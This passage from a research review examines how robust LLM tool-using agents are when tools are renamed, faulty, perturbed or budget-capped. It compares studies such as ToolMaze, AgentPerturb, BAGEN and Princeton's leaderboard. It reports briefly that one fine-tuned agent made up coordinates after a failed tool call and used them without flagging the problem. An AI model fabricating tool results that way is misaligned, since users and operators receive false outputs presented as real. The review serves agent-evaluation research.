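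Lin and colleagues then put random names into the training data, so that the model had to learn from the descriptions. Their Hammer model's performance fell much less when the test names became random. In an experiment with a 1.5B model, masking the names in too many examples slowed learning on the benchmark used for training, but more masking improved results on a different benchmark.

Newer models vary in how much they rely on descriptive tool names. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), Qwen 3 4B stayed at 100% accuracy when 15 tools were renamed `tool_00` to `tool_14`, while the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B fell from 100% to 80%. The effect also depends on the toolset. *Live API-Bench* (2025) replaced function names with numbered labels, and performance fell slightly on one dataset and severely on two others.

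### Twelve map tools

In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) controlled which tools the agent practised with. They wrote twelve simulated tools for a database of places in Beijing. One turns a place's name into coordinates, another turns coordinates into a phone number, and a third turns a phone number into a name. The rest return districts, categories, distances and ticket prices. They replaced the real names and phone numbers with random strings so the model couldn't answer from memory.

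They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 6,050 examples in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to copy worked examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), it makes its own attempts and is rewarded for correct answers in the right format. They then tested each version on 880 questions about other places, first with the original tools and then with changes.

The table gives accuracy at the end of training. For the three kinds of name change, it shows the average of three experiments, each focused on a different tool.

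| Change at test time | Before training | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3% | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Name becomes a synonym | 27.2% | 78.5% | 90.3% |
| Name becomes a random code | 22.4% | 65.2% | 86.0% |
| Old name gets a new meaning, and a new tool does the old job | 20.8% | 49.8% | 68.7% |
| Medical tools replace map tools | 26.8% | 59.2% | 87.8% |
| Tools work in the reverse direction | 20.2% | 39.7% | 43.6% |

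Replacing tool names with random codes lowered the RL agent's score by 5 points and the SFT agent's by 17. Even a small change could make the SFT agent fail. In one run, `search_map_coordinates` had been renamed `search_for_map_coordinates`. The agent called the old name, got an error, made up the coordinates and used them to calculate a distance.

Lv and colleagues conclude that SFT makes agents depend on names and that more training makes this worse, but their detailed results don't support this well. Before training, the model already lost about a quarter of its accuracy when names were random, slightly more than the SFT agent lost after training. The SFT agent also kept a larger share of its accuracy with random names after 800 training steps than after 200 or 400.

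The medical test is better evidence that SFT made the agent dependent on what it had practised. The SFT agent kept 72% of its accuracy on this test, compared with 91% for the model before training and 96% for the RL agent. Even so, it answered twice as many medical questions correctly as the model before training. The medical tools were also less new than they seem, because each did the same job as the map tool it replaced. For example, a tool that found a hospital's coordinates replaced one that found a place's coordinates.

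The hardest test reversed every tool in the chain, which changed how the tools fit together. For example, the tool that had turned a phone number into a name now turned a name into a phone number. Both trained agents kept only 48% of their accuracy, even though the documentation described the new tools correctly. They often still called the tools in the order they had learned in training.

Lv and colleagues also added shortcut tools, such as one that finds a phone number directly from a name. The SFT agent called these at a rate of about 1%, compared with 4% to 15% for the RL agent and 6% to 28% for the model before training. Accuracy hardly changed, presumably because the longer route still worked, so accuracy alone would not have shown that the SFT agent rarely used the new tools.

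However, the RL agent did worse than the SFT agent when the request was buried in irrelevant text. Its accuracy fell from 91.4% to 61.0%, while the SFT agent's fell to 75.2%. Lv and colleagues also replaced the simulated distance tool with a live map API and retrained both agents. The main patterns remained, so the simulation doesn't explain them. But all the results come from one 7B model released in 2024 and a small set of related tools.

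### Small losses with 886 unseen tools

Zou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTool*, found much smaller losses. They trained Qwen3-8B with 460 tools and kept another 886 for testing. Their agent doesn't choose a tool by writing its name. It writes a reason for its choice and then produces a vector, a list of numbers that represents the kind of tool it wants. Software compares this vector, e′, with a vector e_t made from each tool's description:

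```
P(tool t) = exp(−γ‖e′ − e_t‖²) / Σ_j exp(−γ‖e′ − e_j‖²)
```

The closer a tool's vector is to e′, the more likely the agent is to choose it. The parameter γ sets how strongly the agent prefers the closest tools. Adding a new tool requires only a description, so the agent doesn't have to memorise the tool's name.

With only the 886 unseen tools instead of all 1,346, the agent's accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on both HotpotQA and AIME24, a mathematics competition. On HotpotQA, it fell from 45.1% to 43.8%. AIME24 has only 30 questions, so a single answer changes the score by 3.3 points and the test can't reliably detect a small loss.

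These tools were absent from training, but many probably had familiar functions. All 1,346 run code, search for information or process images, and Zou and colleagues didn't split them by function. An unseen search engine may take the same queries and return the same kind of results as one from training. In its successful runs, the agent relied largely on unseen tools, but this is weak evidence of skill because two thirds of the available tools were unseen. Running the same agent without tools would show how much these tasks depend on them.

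### Trying a tool before relying on it

In *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent, ToolMaster, to make test calls before it starts the task, so that it can learn from the results what a tool accepts and returns. They trained it on ToolBench, and two of the tests used other tools: TMDB, a film database, and ToolHop, whose questions require several connected calls.

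| Model | TMDB, before | TMDB, after | ToolHop, before | ToolHop, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.0% | 86.0% | 16.7% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.0% | 82.0% | 38.6% | 45.0% |

The newer model gained less, perhaps because it could already use many of these tools. These gains come from the whole training method, of which the test calls are only one part. On a benchmark with ToolBench tools, Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.4% with the full method and 61.5% when trained without the trial-and-execution examples.

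Gao and colleagues also sorted the ToolHop tools into low, medium and high similarity, based on how closely each tool's documentation resembled that of the training tools. On 330 questions that needed tools from all three groups, an agent trained without trials favoured the most familiar tools, while ToolMaster called tools from each group about equally often. ToolMaster's advantage was also larger on questions that involved an unfamiliar tool. Grouping tools by similarity is more informative than splitting them into seen and unseen, although "low" may only mean less similar than the other tools in the test.

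Test calls take time and use up calls that the agent may need for the task. They are also dangerous when a tool changes something. An agent that tries out `update_reservation_flights` on a real booking may move a passenger to another flight, so it should use a test copy. *ToolCompass* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to direct their test calls towards tools that share a function with known ones. On unfamiliar tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, this raised the success rate by up to 10.71 percentage points over ordinary training.

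### Why the losses differ so much

The results disagree largely because the tests differ in what they keep familiar to the agent. The RL agent in the map experiment lost about 5 points when a tool had a random name and under 4 when the tools were medical. These losses are close to AutoTool's, and in all three cases the tools probably did jobs the agent had practised. The RL agent lost 48 points when the tools worked in reverse, a kind of change that the AutoTool test doesn't include.

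HYSET's losses fall between these extremes. It has to match requests to descriptions, which look less like its training data as the shifts get larger, but it never has to call a tool or plan a sequence.

The models, tasks and training methods also differ, so this explanation needs a direct test. A tester could use one agent and one set of tasks, and test first with held-out tools that closely resemble training tools, then with held-out tools that have new functions, and finally with a changed order of dependencies between tools. Running each test twice, once with the right tools in the prompt and once with a large library to search, would show how much of the difficulty lies in finding a tool and how much in using it.

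## How do budget caps keep recovery from hiding its cost?

A success rate measures how many tasks an agent finished, but not how many tool calls or how much time they took. Suppose that when every tool works, an airline's agent completes 80 of 100 booking changes, with about five tool calls for each. When tools fail, it still completes 80, but makes about 20 calls for each. Its robustness ratio is 1, although the airline pays for four times as many calls and its customers wait longer.

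A budget cap is a fixed limit on the calls, steps, tokens, time or money an agent can use on one task. With a cap of ten calls, most of those successes that took many calls would count as failures, and the ratio would fall.

### What a retry costs

Suppose each attempt at a tool call has a 0.2 chance of a transient failure, independently of the others, and the agent may retry up to three times. It makes a further attempt only if all the earlier ones failed:

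```
average attempts per call     = 1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + 0.2³ = 1.248
chance that all four fail     = 0.2⁴ = 0.0016
```

Allowing up to three retries reduces the share of calls that fail from one in five to one in 625, with about 25% more attempts on average. If the fault is permanent, the call uses all four attempts and still fails.

Retries multiply when two layers of software both retry a failed call. If the scaffold makes three attempts at each call the agent requests, and the agent requests the call three times, the tool receives nine calls. The trajectory may show only three, so testers should count calls where they reach the tool, such as in the fault injector.

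Recovery uses time as well as tokens. The runs in *AgentPerturb* allow three attempts after a rate limit or timeout, with increasing waits that start at 30 seconds. If the wait doubles each time, a request that never succeeds takes at least 90 seconds, and a whole run on one of the two benchmarks may last only 30 minutes. Retries by the scaffold take time but use hardly any tokens. A retry by the agent usually uses more tokens because the model has to process the trajectory again before it writes the new call.

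### Measuring wasted calls

ToolMaze lists every valid route through each task, so Zhu and colleagues can compare an agent's recovery with the shortest one possible:

```
recovery cost = 1 − c*/max(c, c*)    if the run succeeds
              = 1                    if the run fails
```

Here c is the number of tool calls from the first faulty result to the end of the run, and c* is the smallest number that could have completed the task from that point. If four calls were enough and the agent made ten, the cost is 0.6. Calls before the fault don't count, so a slow start doesn't raise the cost.

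The average is harder to interpret because it combines wasted calls with failed runs. A cost of 0.6 could come from an agent that always succeeds but makes two and a half times the necessary calls, or from one that recovers perfectly in 40% of runs and fails in the rest. With a prompt that warned of tool failures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average cost of 0.23 on explicit transient faults. It also failed 24.5% of those runs, which is enough to account for the entire 0.23.

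For silent permanent faults, the average score across models was above 0.7. Most of those runs failed, and a failed run scores 1 whether it stopped after two calls or twenty, so the average is weak evidence for Zhu and colleagues' view that the agents made many unnecessary calls. A run that never encounters the fault gets a score of 0, so an agent that breaks down before reaching the faulty tool looks efficient. Reporting the success rate and, separately, the extra calls in successful runs would be clearer.

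### A few runs can cause most of the cost

*AgentPerturb* alters the instructions, context or tool descriptions in long tasks, and its analysis of token use covers one model, Hunyuan-3-High. Successful runs used 73% more tokens on average with the alterations than without, but the median barely changed because a few very long runs caused the increase. Across all runs, including failed ones, the agent completed 44% fewer tasks per million tokens with the alterations than without.

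Some of the waste came from guessing. In one published run, the context listed an unavailable search function and the wrong document tool. It also included an instruction to check the real schema, but the agent tried different argument formats until one worked at step 6. In the clean run, the agent had made the same call at step 2.

Of the changes to the tools, false descriptions increased token use the most, adding about 98,000 tokens to the average successful run. Listing a nonexistent tool added none. A call based on a false description may return no error, so the agent gets no signal to stop and reread. However, these groups had only 19 and 23 cases and covered different tasks.

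In a made-up example of such a tail, ten clean runs succeed with 100,000 tokens each. Under perturbation, nine still use 100,000 and one loops until it has used 830,000, which raises total token use by the same 73%.

| Condition | Successes | Total tokens | Successes per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 | 1,000,000 | 10.0 |
| Perturbed, no cap | 10 | 1,730,000 | 5.8 |
| Perturbed, 300,000 tokens per run | 9 | 1,200,000 | 7.5 |

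The cap loses one success and saves 530,000 tokens, without affecting the nine ordinary runs. If the extra tokens were spread evenly across all the runs, each would use 173,000. The same cap would then stop none of them and save nothing, and a cap low enough to save tokens would stop them all. Testers therefore need the whole distribution of token use, or at least the median and a high percentile, before they choose a cap.

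The real tail may be longer than *AgentPerturb* suggests. It reports results for only 25 of the 79 tasks in one benchmark, because the other tasks had versions that didn't finish within the researchers' computing budget. Tasks that set off long loops were probably less likely to finish.

### Setting and enforcing a cap

A reasonable starting point for a budget cap is a level of resource use that nearly all successful clean runs stay under, plus an allowance for recovery. A cap at the average for clean runs would stop many runs that have nothing wrong with them. ToolMaze stops every run after 25 steps, and its longest solutions take 15 calls, so every task leaves some room for recovery.

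Clean and perturbed runs need the same cap. If only the perturbed runs were capped, either the perturbation or the cap could have lowered the score. If the perturbed runs had a higher cap, the extra allowance would hide some of the additional work that recovery takes. *The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026) applies equal limits in a study of how written plans steer agents. Every full task allows 60 responses from the agent and 16 from the simulated user. Running out counts as a failure, and the reported calls and tokens include failed runs. Without those runs, the figures would omit the calls and tokens an agent uses when it loops before failing.

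With a single cap, an agent can use up its whole budget on retries before it tries another approach. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026) therefore count retries, replanning and tool changes separately, and also limit time and cost. Failed attempts count against the budget too, because they have already used time and money.

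Software usually checks the budget between calls, so a run can exceed it. For example, an agent that has used 98,000 of its 100,000 tokens passes the check, and a tool result of 15,000 tokens then takes it to 113,000. Several calls sent at once can also pass the same check and together exceed the cap. Limiting the size of each response and reserving enough budget for the largest one prevent most overshoots. Otherwise, the tester should record the actual total and count the run as a failure if it exceeds the cap.

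The cap also has to leave the agent enough budget to stop safely. If an agent cancels a flight and reaches its limit before it books the new one, the customer has no flight. The scaffold can keep a small reserve that the agent may use only to finish or undo such a change, or to transfer the customer to staff.

### Does a tight cap fail sound but slow agents?

A budget cap can penalize an agent for being careful. An agent that checks whether a booking went through before it retries makes one more call than an agent that just books again. If the cap allows only the smaller number of calls, the careful agent fails. No single cap avoids this problem, so testers should report success at several caps.

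Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *ToolMisuseBench*, do this with the following score, reported for caps of 4, 8, 16 and 32 calls:

```
S(k) = share of all tasks completed with at most k tool calls
```

A tester can run each task once under the largest cap and then count the successes that would also have fitted under smaller caps. This works only if the agent would have acted the same way under a smaller cap, so the tester has to run the tasks separately under each cap if the agent can see its remaining budget. Dividing S(k), the success rate within budget k, under perturbation by S(k) under clean conditions gives a robustness ratio for each budget. Comparing these ratios across budgets shows whether perturbation makes the agent fail or only slows it down.

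ToolMisuseBench limits steps, calls and retries, and injects timeouts, rate limits, authorization failures, changed schemas and misleading error messages. The published results cover 1,000 tasks and three simple rule-based programs, with no language model. All three completed 25% of the tasks at every cap. Sigdel and Baral conclude that planning matters more than the size of the cap. But the programs made only about three calls per task, so raising the cap could make little difference. For a language model that keeps trying, the completion rate could depend much more on the cap.

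Two of the programs repaired faulty arguments, which raised recovery on timeout tasks from zero to 50.2%. Success on those tasks rose only from 49.9% to 50.2%, while the average number of calls across all tasks rose from 2.95 to 3.25. A higher recovery rate can therefore come with more calls and almost no additional completed tasks.

The cap can also change which method looks best. Suresh Babu and Agrawal simulated 100 tasks with injected faults and compared three recovery methods, each with the same number of attempts. Targeted recovery matches its response to the type of fault. The table gives success rates in per cent.

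| Recovery attempts allowed | Targeted recovery | Replan from the start | Retry only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.0 | 88.2 | 85.3 |
| 2 | 97.8 | 94.3 | 93.8 |
| 3 | 99.2 | 97.8 | 96.7 |
| 5 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 99.2 |

Targeted recovery beats retrying by almost nine points when the cap is one attempt, but by less than one point when the cap is five. A tester who used only the five-attempt cap would see little reason to diagnose faults.

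Methods allowed the same number of recovery attempts can still use different numbers of calls. With one attempt, targeted recovery averaged 3.13 calls per task to tools, the model and a verifier, while retrying averaged 2.15. Retrying with two attempts succeeded nearly as often as targeted recovery with one, and probably still used fewer calls. Most of targeted recovery's extra calls went to the verifier, which checks each result. In another experiment by Suresh Babu and Agrawal, removing the verifier saved one call per task without lowering success, because the injected faults were easy to detect. Targeted recovery might therefore also succeed more often than retrying when both use the same number of calls, but this comparison didn't include a language model. When the researchers added one in a test of ten tasks, every method succeeded every time, so the test couldn't show which was better.

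Applying the same cap to every model can still favour some of them. *GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) tested seven models on hardware design with a limit of 4,096 output tokens per response. Three models reached the limit and returned no usable code on up to 22 of 60 tasks. When Bhadra raised the limit to 16,384, one model moved from fifth place to first, while the models that had never reached the old limit changed little. The cap is the most likely explanation, but the second test ran eight days later with a changed response parser, and the providers may have updated the models in between. The tasks didn't test robustness, but the same thing could happen in a robustness test if one model reasons longer after an error.

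### Ten more rounds or one hint

Tian and colleagues tested whether agents fail mainly because they run out of attempts, in which case a larger budget would fix much of the problem. They used 200 tasks from ToolBench-X, where every injected fault has a way around it. After a failed run, each of five models got either ten more rounds or a short explanation of what was wrong with the tools.

The ten extra rounds raised accuracy by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points, and the hint raised it by 25.5 to 35.5. GPT-5.4 mini reached 52.0% with the extra rounds and 84.0% with the hint, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 53.5% and 77.5%. So in most of the failed runs, the agent could have completed the task if it had known what was wrong.

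The test also gives a rough estimate of how a cap affects accuracy. On these tasks, ruling out the ten extra rounds would have lowered accuracy by at most 11.5 points. In ordinary use, extra rounds might help even less, because the agent wouldn't have a grader to tell it that its answer was wrong. It wouldn't have the hint either, since somebody has to know the fault to write it.

Across the twelve models in the main ToolBench-X test, the number of calls correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.33). Among failed runs, 48.6% involved many further calls without recovery, and 26.7% stopped early or ended in an invalid answer. A lower cap would reduce the number of calls in the long failures, but it wouldn't help agents that give up too soon.

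More elaborate recovery can also cost more without helping. *ChromaFlow* (Mittal, 2026) compared two versions of an agent on 53 GAIA questions. The simpler version answered 29 correctly, and the one with more planning and recovery steps answered 27. The estimated cost rose from $197 to $232, or from about $6.80 to $8.60 per correct answer. A difference of two questions is well within chance for single runs, so the added steps may not have made the agent worse, but there is no sign that the extra spending helped. Mittal attributes part of the waste to retrying after errors that repetition can't fix, such as a wrong file path.

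### Can agents tell when a task will exceed its budget?

An agent that could foresee failure could stop before reaching the cap. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The models had to solve a box-pushing puzzle, answer questions by searching, repair software and manage a simulated warehouse.

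Each model first worked through a task without a budget cap. Lin and colleagues then replayed the run one turn at a time and asked the same model how much more budget it would need. The model could answer with a range or say the task was impossible. They kept these questions out of the original run because answering them also uses tokens.

In all 20 combinations of model and task type, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Success at the task was also a poor predictor of accurate estimates. On the search questions, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate, 75.8%, but its estimated ranges contained the true remaining cost only 23.1% of the time, compared with 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

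Even so, the estimates were good enough to save tokens. Lin and colleagues calculated the effect of ending a run when the model first labeled the task impossible.

| Model | Tokens saved in failed runs | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.8% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 2.2% |

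The last column gives false alarms as a share of estimates, and one run contains several estimates, so the risk to a whole run is higher. Overall success fell by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A single early "impossible" is enough to stop a run, so the savings can be large even though the models are usually optimistic until late in a run. The figures leave out the resources used to ask for an estimate at every turn, which would reduce the savings. Savings on short search tasks were almost zero because these tasks tended to end before any alarm.

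Fine-tuning on the puzzle raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the simpler judgement, whether a run would succeed, from 25.5% to about 90%. But even after further training with rewards, the cost ranges it predicted contained the true cost only 47% of the time.

None of these tasks had injected faults, so the study doesn't show how well agents estimate the cost of recovering from a broken tool. The agents were optimistic even without faults, so an operator shouldn't rely on an agent to enforce its own budget. Early stopping works better alongside a fixed cap than in place of one.

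### When replanning is the bottleneck

When an agent controls a robot or vehicle, a good new plan is useless if it arrives too late. Each time the agent replans, the model must process the run's history, which grows with every step and with every other agent that sends messages. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) measured how often replanning calls missed a deadline in three simulators, with 10 to 30 runs per method.

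| Task | Deadline | Missed without a budget | Missed with a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation in Meta Habitat | 2.5 s | 85.5% | 4.7% |
| Passing a shoe in RoboFactory | 0.25 s | 100% | 50.0% |
| Eight agents at an AirSim intersection | 2.5 s | 100% | 4.7% |

Every run succeeded in both conditions, so the success rate gave no hint of the missed deadlines.

The budget comes from a controller called BRACE. When something triggers replanning, such as repeated failed actions, BRACE allows it only under two further conditions:

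```
steps since the last replanning call  ≥ δ
steps since the last change of plan   ≥ ω
```

The first limit prevents a burst of replanning calls, and the second gives a new plan time to work. BRACE then sets a token limit and a deadline for the call, and a separate component cuts less useful text from the history to meet the token limit. After repeated failures, the controller can relax these rules, because a stuck robot may need a new plan immediately.

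In the navigation test, most of the improvement came from shortening the history. Shortening it without the controller also cut missed deadlines to single digits, and keeping only the most recent 20 tokens eliminated them. In another set of navigation tasks, agents succeeded 53.3% of the time whether they never replanned or replanned an average of 4.5 times per run, so replanning added work without improving success.

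A harder version of the shoe task shows that robots sometimes need to replan. Robots that kept their original plan or replanned without a budget always failed, while those using BRACE and the shortened history succeeded in 80% of runs. A real robot arm picking up fruit succeeded in 8% of runs with a single plan, 24% with unbudgeted replanning and 40% with BRACE, which also reduced average replanning calls per run from 3.4 to 1.9. Liu and colleagues didn't test the controller and the shorter history separately in these two experiments, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

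## Are stronger models more robust, and why do studies disagree?

Stronger models tend to lose a smaller share of their performance when conditions get worse, but the trend is weak and has many exceptions. Studies disagree about the size of the losses largely because they introduce different faults. An agent that copes with a brief tool timeout may still fail when the tool stays down or returns a false value.

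### Ten models in one test

*AgentPerturb* makes the broadest comparison of recent models. It changes one of four things that an agent reads: the user's request, the written procedures for the task, the context carried over from earlier conversation, or the tool definitions. Each change removes needed information, adds irrelevant material or introduces an error, which gives twelve combinations. In a coding task, for example, the agent might lose an earlier error report from its context, or see a tool listed as `search-code` when the server only accepts `search_code`.

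One language model wrote the changes, and another checked that the goal was the same and that a solution still existed. If a change removed something essential, the agent could ask a simulated user for it. The first model was told to write versions that a careless agent would follow and a careful one would question, so the changes are probably harsher than ordinary mistakes.

Twenty-five tasks came from APEX-Agents, which covers work in banking, consulting and law, and 25 came from Toolathlon, which covers long tasks across several software applications. Each model worked in the Codex scaffold and attempted every task once in its clean version and once in each of its twelve altered versions. APEX-Agents gives partial credit, while Toolathlon scores each task as pass or fail.

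The capability scores in the table come from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The losses are relative to each model's clean score.

| Model | Capability | APEX-Agents, clean | Loss | Toolathlon, clean | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 81.0 | 15.8% | 32.0 | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 85.5 | 5.7% | 34.0 | 12.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 60 | 40.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 | 28.1% |
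| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | 64.0 | 43.1% | 12.0 | 40.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53 | 84.0 | 4.4% | 32.0 | 24.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 72.0 | 27.4% | 16.0 | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 52 | 88.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 | 23.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 45 | 68.0 | 14.1% | 24.0 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan 3 | 42 | 64.0 | 15.5% | 16.0 | 48.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 41 | 56.0 | 40.5% | 24.0 | 22.1% |

Every model's score fell on both benchmarks. The average score fell by 21.8% on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon. The average of the ten models' individual percentage losses on Toolathlon is higher, at 29.9%, because models with low clean scores tended to lose a larger share of their score.

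The three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others on average. But the rank correlation between capability and robustness, calculated from the table, is only about 0.3 on APEX-Agents and 0.4 on Toolathlon. With ten models, a correlation would have to be around 0.65 to be statistically significant. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash are one point apart in capability, but Flash lost more than ten times as much as Pro on APEX-Agents and about the same on Toolathlon.

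The order of the models also changes almost completely from one benchmark to the other. Some of that is probably due to noise in the clean scores, which are based on 25 runs each, compared with 300 for the altered versions. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 7.1 on the altered Toolathlon tasks, but GLM-5.2 looks much less robust (a loss of 55.6% rather than 40.8%) only because it solved four of the clean tasks and Qwen solved three. Kimi K3's tiny loss on APEX-Agents should also be interpreted cautiously, since its clean score was lower than the score its predecessor, K2.6, achieved with the alterations. K3's score may have had less room to fall because of whatever held it back on the clean tasks.

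### Which changes did the damage

Five of the models have separate scores for all twelve combinations. On APEX-Agents, changes to procedures hurt these models most, and irrelevant material did more harm than missing or incorrect information. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request was by far the most damaging change. That result partly measures whether an agent asks a clarifying question when it should, which is a different skill from handling bad information.

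The APEX-Agents result also seems to mix the effect of the flaws with the effect of adding text. The benchmark has no earlier conversations, so a language model invented one for each task and put the flaw into it. The altered procedures were also added text, in notes appended to the request. Each task had only one clean run, apparently without any of this text. A second baseline with the same text but no flaw would separate the two effects.

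*AgentPerturb* analyses individual edits to tool definitions only for Hunyuan 3. Rewriting a tool's description lowered the model's success rate by 21.1 points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5.3 points and adding a fake one by 4.3. According to one rewritten description, `read_text_file` could open only certain file types. The tool still opened the others, so an agent that believed the description would never see an error showing that it was wrong.

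These percentages represent very few tasks, though. The loss from rewritten descriptions is a net four tasks out of 19, and the other two losses are one task each. In the earlier drift experiment, Qwen3.5-9B lost only four examples out of 300 when descriptions changed. But those changes added outdated examples and marketing language, while the Hunyuan edits could misstate what a tool does. A false description is plausibly more harmful than a cluttered one, but 19 tasks are too few to show how much more.

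### Thirty failures by one model

The researchers also read all 30 pairs of runs in which DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded on the clean task and failed on the altered one. In 27 of the failed runs, the model never said that a value or conclusion might be wrong. In two others, it briefly expressed doubt. In the remaining run, it clearly identified a problem but then gave up without asking the user or rechecking the source. The model did not attribute the trouble to a faulty instruction, context or tool in any of the 30 failed runs.

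The most common first error, in 13 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and carry it into the answer. Other first errors included invented identifiers, faulty code and omitted requirements.

A published APEX-Agents run shows how missing information can lead to a wrong answer without an obvious failure. The task was to calculate how much enterprise value an acquisition would add. The buyer trades at 17.1 times earnings and pays 4.5 times earnings for a company that earns $466 million. The alteration removed the 17.1 from notes in the earlier conversation, but the figure still appeared twice in a slide deck the agent could open.

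```
correct answer  = (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6 million dollars
agent's answer  =         4.5  × 466 = 2,097.0 million dollars
```

The agent had calculated the purchase price. The user told it to hold the buyer's multiples constant, which should have prompted it to look for them, but it dismissed that instruction as irrelevant. It could have reopened the deck or asked the user.

This audit shows how some failures happen, but not how often agents notice flawed inputs. It left out successful runs, where agents would be most likely to have usefully doubted their inputs. It also explains little of Flash's large loss on APEX-Agents. The average score fell by 41 points across 300 altered runs, and the ten APEX-Agents failures in the audit can account for only about three of those points. Most of the loss must have come from other runs, probably ones that earned partial credit.

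### Does recovery improve with size?

In the ToolMaze experiments, Zhu and colleagues fitted straight lines relating the results of six open-weight models to the logarithm of their total parameter counts. Each tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of 17.85 points in success on clean tasks but only 4.88 points in recovery from faults. They conclude that recovery improves 3.66 times more slowly than ordinary task performance.

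Six models are too few to support such a precise ratio, and the fit has no uncertainty interval. Three of the six are Qwen models with 27, 35 and 397 billion parameters. Their clean success rates with the standard prompt were 42.25%, 41.5% and 42.0%, so size made no visible difference among them. The slope must therefore come from comparing Qwen with GLM-5.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax-M2.7, which different companies trained on different data. Total parameter count is also a rough measure, since the largest Qwen model uses only 17 billion of its parameters for each token.

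The recovery rate is an average over four kinds of fault. Most models already handle one kind well and do badly on the silent ones, which could flatten the fitted line whatever effect size has. The fit supports only the weaker claim that, among these six models, a much better clean score didn't bring an equally large improvement in recovery. Iannillo and colleagues also found no advantage for the larger of two gpt-oss models, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

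Extra reasoning doesn't reliably help. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, compared reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families, which controls for much more than the ToolMaze fit does. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their plans 10.4 points more often, with no detectable difference in recovery. The 1,920 trials covered only six models and 24 tasks. Rabanser and colleagues, by contrast, found reasoning models generally more reliable, although their measure of reliability also includes consistency and predictability.

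### Near-perfect scores at Princeton

On Princeton's leaderboard, 12 of 15 agents have a robustness ratio of at least 0.95 under tool faults, averaged over τ-bench and GAIA. Under format changes, the ratios range from 0.82 to 1.00. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives a combined robustness, including rewording, of 0.95 on GAIA and 0.97 on τ-bench.

A model doesn't need to be strong to score high here. Claude 3 Haiku, the least accurate of the 15, has a perfect 1.00 under faults. The few low scores don't follow capability closely either. GPT-5.2 without reasoning averages 0.81 under faults. Princeton reports a score of 1.00 for it on τ-bench, so its GAIA score must be about 0.62, a serious loss that the average partly hides.

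The faults themselves were mild. Rabanser and colleagues set the fault rate at 20% of calls. Nine in ten faults were timeouts, server errors, rate limits or network errors, and the rest were incomplete, malformed or empty results. None was a plausible wrong value. The paper describes the retries that follow as the agent's, but its pseudocode puts them in the software around the tool. That software tries the call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, before the agent sees anything. If the experiment followed the pseudocode, few faults reached the agent:

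```
chance that a call visibly fails         = 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021
chance of at least one in ten calls      = 1 − 0.979¹⁰           = 0.19
```

Even an agent that gave up at every visible failure would then complete about 81% of the ten-call tasks it could otherwise do. One that called the tool again would nearly always succeed, because each call fails or succeeds independently. We would therefore expect scores close to 1 from this design, and they are weak evidence of how agents handle harder faults.

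The format changes were also mild. In the airline tasks, `reservation_id` became `reservationId`, 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM, and the tool put its result inside an extra layer of data. The agent saw the new parameter names in the tool definitions, and software translated the names in its calls back to the old ones. The protocol has a more severe setting with abbreviated names and restructured data, but the main results use the medium setting.

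Rabanser and colleagues say that their tests cover only a limited range of the disruptions agents meet in deployment, and leave out schema migrations, new API versions and shifting document layouts. They also used just one scaffold per benchmark and warn that other scaffolds could give qualitatively different results.

### Where the studies differ

The table compares Princeton's fault test with two studies that found large losses.

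| | Rabanser and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Iannillo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault type | 90% explicit errors, no plausible wrong values | Explicit errors and implausible values, tested separately | 71% explicit errors, 19% wrong or malformed results, 10% delays and hangs |
| Persistence | New draw for every call | One call or every call, tested separately | 91% permanent |
| Injection rate | 20% of calls, possibly before automatic retries | A fixed fault in each task, or one per branch in the most complex tasks | A fault drawn at the first call and usually applied to all later ones |
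| Way out | Call again | Call again, switch tools, or stop and report | Usually none |
| Scaffold | One for each benchmark | One, with up to 25 steps | Three |
| Newest models | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro | gpt-oss-20B and 120B |
| Scoring | Database state or exact answer, as a ratio capped at 1 | Task success and recovery rate | Language-model judge, out of 10 |
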